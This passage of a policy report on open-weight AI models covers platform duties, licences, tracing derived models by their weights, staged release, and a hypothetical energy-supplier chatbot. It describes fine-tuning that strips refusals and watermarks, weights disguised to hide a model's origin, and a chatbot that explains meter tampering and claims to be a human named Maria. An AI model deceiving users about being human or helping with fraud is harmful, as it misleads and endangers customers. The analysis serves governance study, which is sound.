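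Hosts know which models people download most, so they could check those without testing everything. They can run a short refusal test or attach a warning that stays visible even if the uploader writes a poor model card. Removing a file doesn't delete existing copies, so a host can more easily slow the spread of a model stripped of its safeguards than stop it.

California imposes separate duties on platforms that distribute content. From January 2027, social networks, search engines and other large platforms with more than two million monthly users must check what they distribute for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove the data. Modifying a model's weights doesn't affect these duties, but they can't supply a mark that the model never added. In the EU, Slaughter and May (2026) considers it unsettled who would be liable if someone removed the mark from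 a deepfake and spread it widely. The provider, the person who removed the mark and the platform might each blame one of the others.

### How far a licence reaches

A licence has little force unless the developer can identify the person breaking it and has the means to sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The terms can also disappear when someone modifies the model, since a sizeable minority of the derived models that Laufer and colleagues examined had a different licence from their parent model.

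A law that binds modifiers directly avoids this weakness. California's separate law on training data applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model, as Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) explain in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*. These companies must disclose information in 12 categories, including the sources of the data and whether it contains personal information, even if they never received the original developer's terms. Developers can still use a licence to tell people about such duties.

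### Tracing an altered model to its parent

When several parties modify a model in turn, their duties are easier to enforce if someone can establish where the model came from. Uploaders may omit this information, and the model's output about who made it can be wrong.

The weights are better evidence of a model's ancestry. Training starts from random numbers, so separately trained models end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only a little, so a descendant stays much closer to its parent than to any unrelated model. An ancestry test compares two models' weights layer by layer and estimates how likely such a close match would be if the models were unrelated. The resemblance usually survives quantization too, because rounding changes each weight only slightly.

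Comparing two models' weights to check whether one was derived from the other requires both files, so it can't help a customer who sees only a chat window. It will also miss distillation, which copies no weights. A merged model may match several parents, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can disguise the weights. Even a correct match identifies only the parent model and doesn't show who modified it.

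Accuracy also depends on how many comparisons the tester makes. Suppose a test wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 1,000, and a host compares each upload with 500 possible parents. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A test that is 99.9% accurate on each comparison could wrongly link about two in five unrelated uploads to a parent model if it compares each upload with hundreds of candidates. Casper and colleagues list tracing models as an open technical problem. A regulator should ask for the test's error rates on ordinary fine-tuned models, merged models and deliberately disguised ones before using a match to decide who receives a legal notice.

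### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can keep some control for longer by widening access gradually. Thinking Machines suggests options such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers and access for vetted defenders. Each step would depend on evidence from the last. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar tiered system in which a developer opens a model only after credible evidence that the risks can be managed.

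Hosted fine-tuning is probably the most useful stage for learning how long safeguards last. Customers modify the model for their own reasons, using data the developer would never have thought to test. The developer can then check whether refusals, watermarks and disclosure survive in each customer's version, and improve the original before publishing it. Developers learn much less about the effects of modification from watching people use an unmodified model through an API.

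The results will still be too favourable in one respect, because people who plan to misuse a model are unlikely to volunteer for a monitored service. Delay also has drawbacks. Thinking Machines warns that the stages must move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to remain relevant. Özcan and colleagues observe that no common standard governs when a model is safe to open, so a careful developer may hold one back while a competitor publishes an equally capable one.

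To keep staged release from being only a marketing schedule, a regulator could require the developer to write down, before each stage, which findings would delay the next one.

### Whether to put the burden before release or after it

Those who want heavier duties before release point out that nobody can recall published weights. A developer can spend months testing a model while it can still change or withhold it, and it usually knows more about the model than anyone who will later modify it. Modifiers may be anonymous, short of money or in another country. Casper and colleagues note that long chains of modification make it hard to determine who is accountable for a harm. Many modifiers also don't know that they have weakened a model's safeguards, so punishing them afterwards would deter little. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety while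 capabilities are growing, and that waiting for clear proof of harm could mean acting only after dangerous weights are public.

Those who would rather regulate modifiers and users reply that a developer can't foresee what thousands of strangers will do with its model. A company that turns the model into a medical adviser knows what the product is for, chooses the data used to adapt it and can test the result. Heavy duties before release would also fall hardest on universities and small firms, which might keep their models private or never build them. Losing public models would hurt outside researchers too. The release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and Thinking Machines warns that without strong open models, expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories. A strict rule in one country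 would also not remove an equally capable model published in another.

The economic part of this case rests on indirect evidence. Özcan and colleagues cite a study projecting that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national GDP worldwide in the long run, but they concede that little research measures the benefits of advanced open-weight models specifically. Most open-source software also can't help someone build a weapon, so its record is weak evidence about the risks of open-weight models.

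The disagreement is largely about how many people have to misbehave before serious harm follows. A chatbot that fails to say it is an AI harms the customers of one identifiable company, which can correct the fault within days. Duties on operators work well in such cases, and a heavy duty on the original developer would add cost without preventing later fine-tuning from undoing the developer's work. If a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, one anonymous modifier would be enough to cause serious harm, and a fine afterwards would come too late. The argument for duties before release is much stronger for that kind of danger, even though such duties will sometimes keep a useful model closed.

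### A customer-service chatbot

Tarn is an imaginary energy supplier with customers in Ireland and California. It downloads an open chat model with 30 billion weights that another company trained on 10 trillion tokens. Tarn fine-tunes it on 60 million tokens of conversations between customers and human staff and launches it as a support chatbot in November 2026.

By the usual estimate, the original training took

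6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

and Tarn's fine-tuning took at most 1.1 × 10¹⁹. A third of the original would be 6 × 10²³, so Tarn is about 55,000 times below the EU threshold and does not become a model provider. The original is also below the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But Tarn offers the chatbot under its own name, which makes it the provider of a system.

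| What the fine-tuning or Tarn's own choices removed | Who answers in the EU | Who answers under California's disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Nobody under the AI Act, in this example | Nobody; these laws don't cover refusals |
| The watermark in its text | Tarn | Nobody; the marking duty leaves out text |
| The hidden mark in its voice messages | Tarn | Tarn, with a duty on the developer if it finds out |
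| The habit of saying it is an AI | Tarn | Tarn, from 2027, if it counts as a large business |

Tarn fine-tuned its chatbot on conversations in which its staff rarely refused anything, and the chatbot then explains to a customer how to tamper with an electricity meter. The Act contains no general duty to refuse such a request. The developer's model was too small for the rules on severe risks, which wouldn't have covered meter fraud anyway. Tarn may still be liable under general law for what its service tells people. Only Tarn can fix this chatbot, by retraining it or adding a filter.

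The developer trained a watermark into the weights, but Tarn's fine-tuning has made it undetectable in most chat answers. Article 50 requires Tarn to mark the text. The developer had no such duty because it published only weights. Tarn runs the chatbot on its own servers, so it can watermark the text as it is generated and doesn't need to repair the watermark in the weights.

Tarn later adds recorded voice messages, using a speech model licensed from a second developer, and switches off the hidden mark because it slows the service down. In California, Tarn is probably a covered provider itself. GitHub and its partners read the law as covering companies that modify and deploy a system. If the speech developer learns of the change at nine on a Monday morning, it has until nine on Thursday to terminate Tarn's permission or send a notice. If the notice arrives at that deadline, Tarn has until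 nine the following Monday to restore the mark or stop. The speech developer has broken no rule by failing to notice the change earlier.

When customers ask who they are talking to, the chatbot now says that it is Maria from the Cork office, because the human staff introduced themselves that way. Tarn has to correct this under Article 50. A banner above the chat window meets the requirement for an opening notice, and a line in the system prompt may restore honest answers, though Tarn needs to test it with many wordings of the question. California's companion chatbot law excludes ordinary customer-service bots, but Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that a new law will require large businesses to disclose their AI chatbots from 2027.

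If Tarn uploads its fine-tuned weights for others to use, its banner, system prompt and new watermark stay on its servers. The next company downloads a model that identifies itself as Maria and refuses fewer requests than the model Tarn started with. Article 50 doesn't require Tarn to warn anyone, since it is now publishing only weights, but California's training-data law may require it to disclose where its data came from. A careful reader who learns from that disclosure that the model was trained on conversations with human staff would know to ask the model whether it is human.
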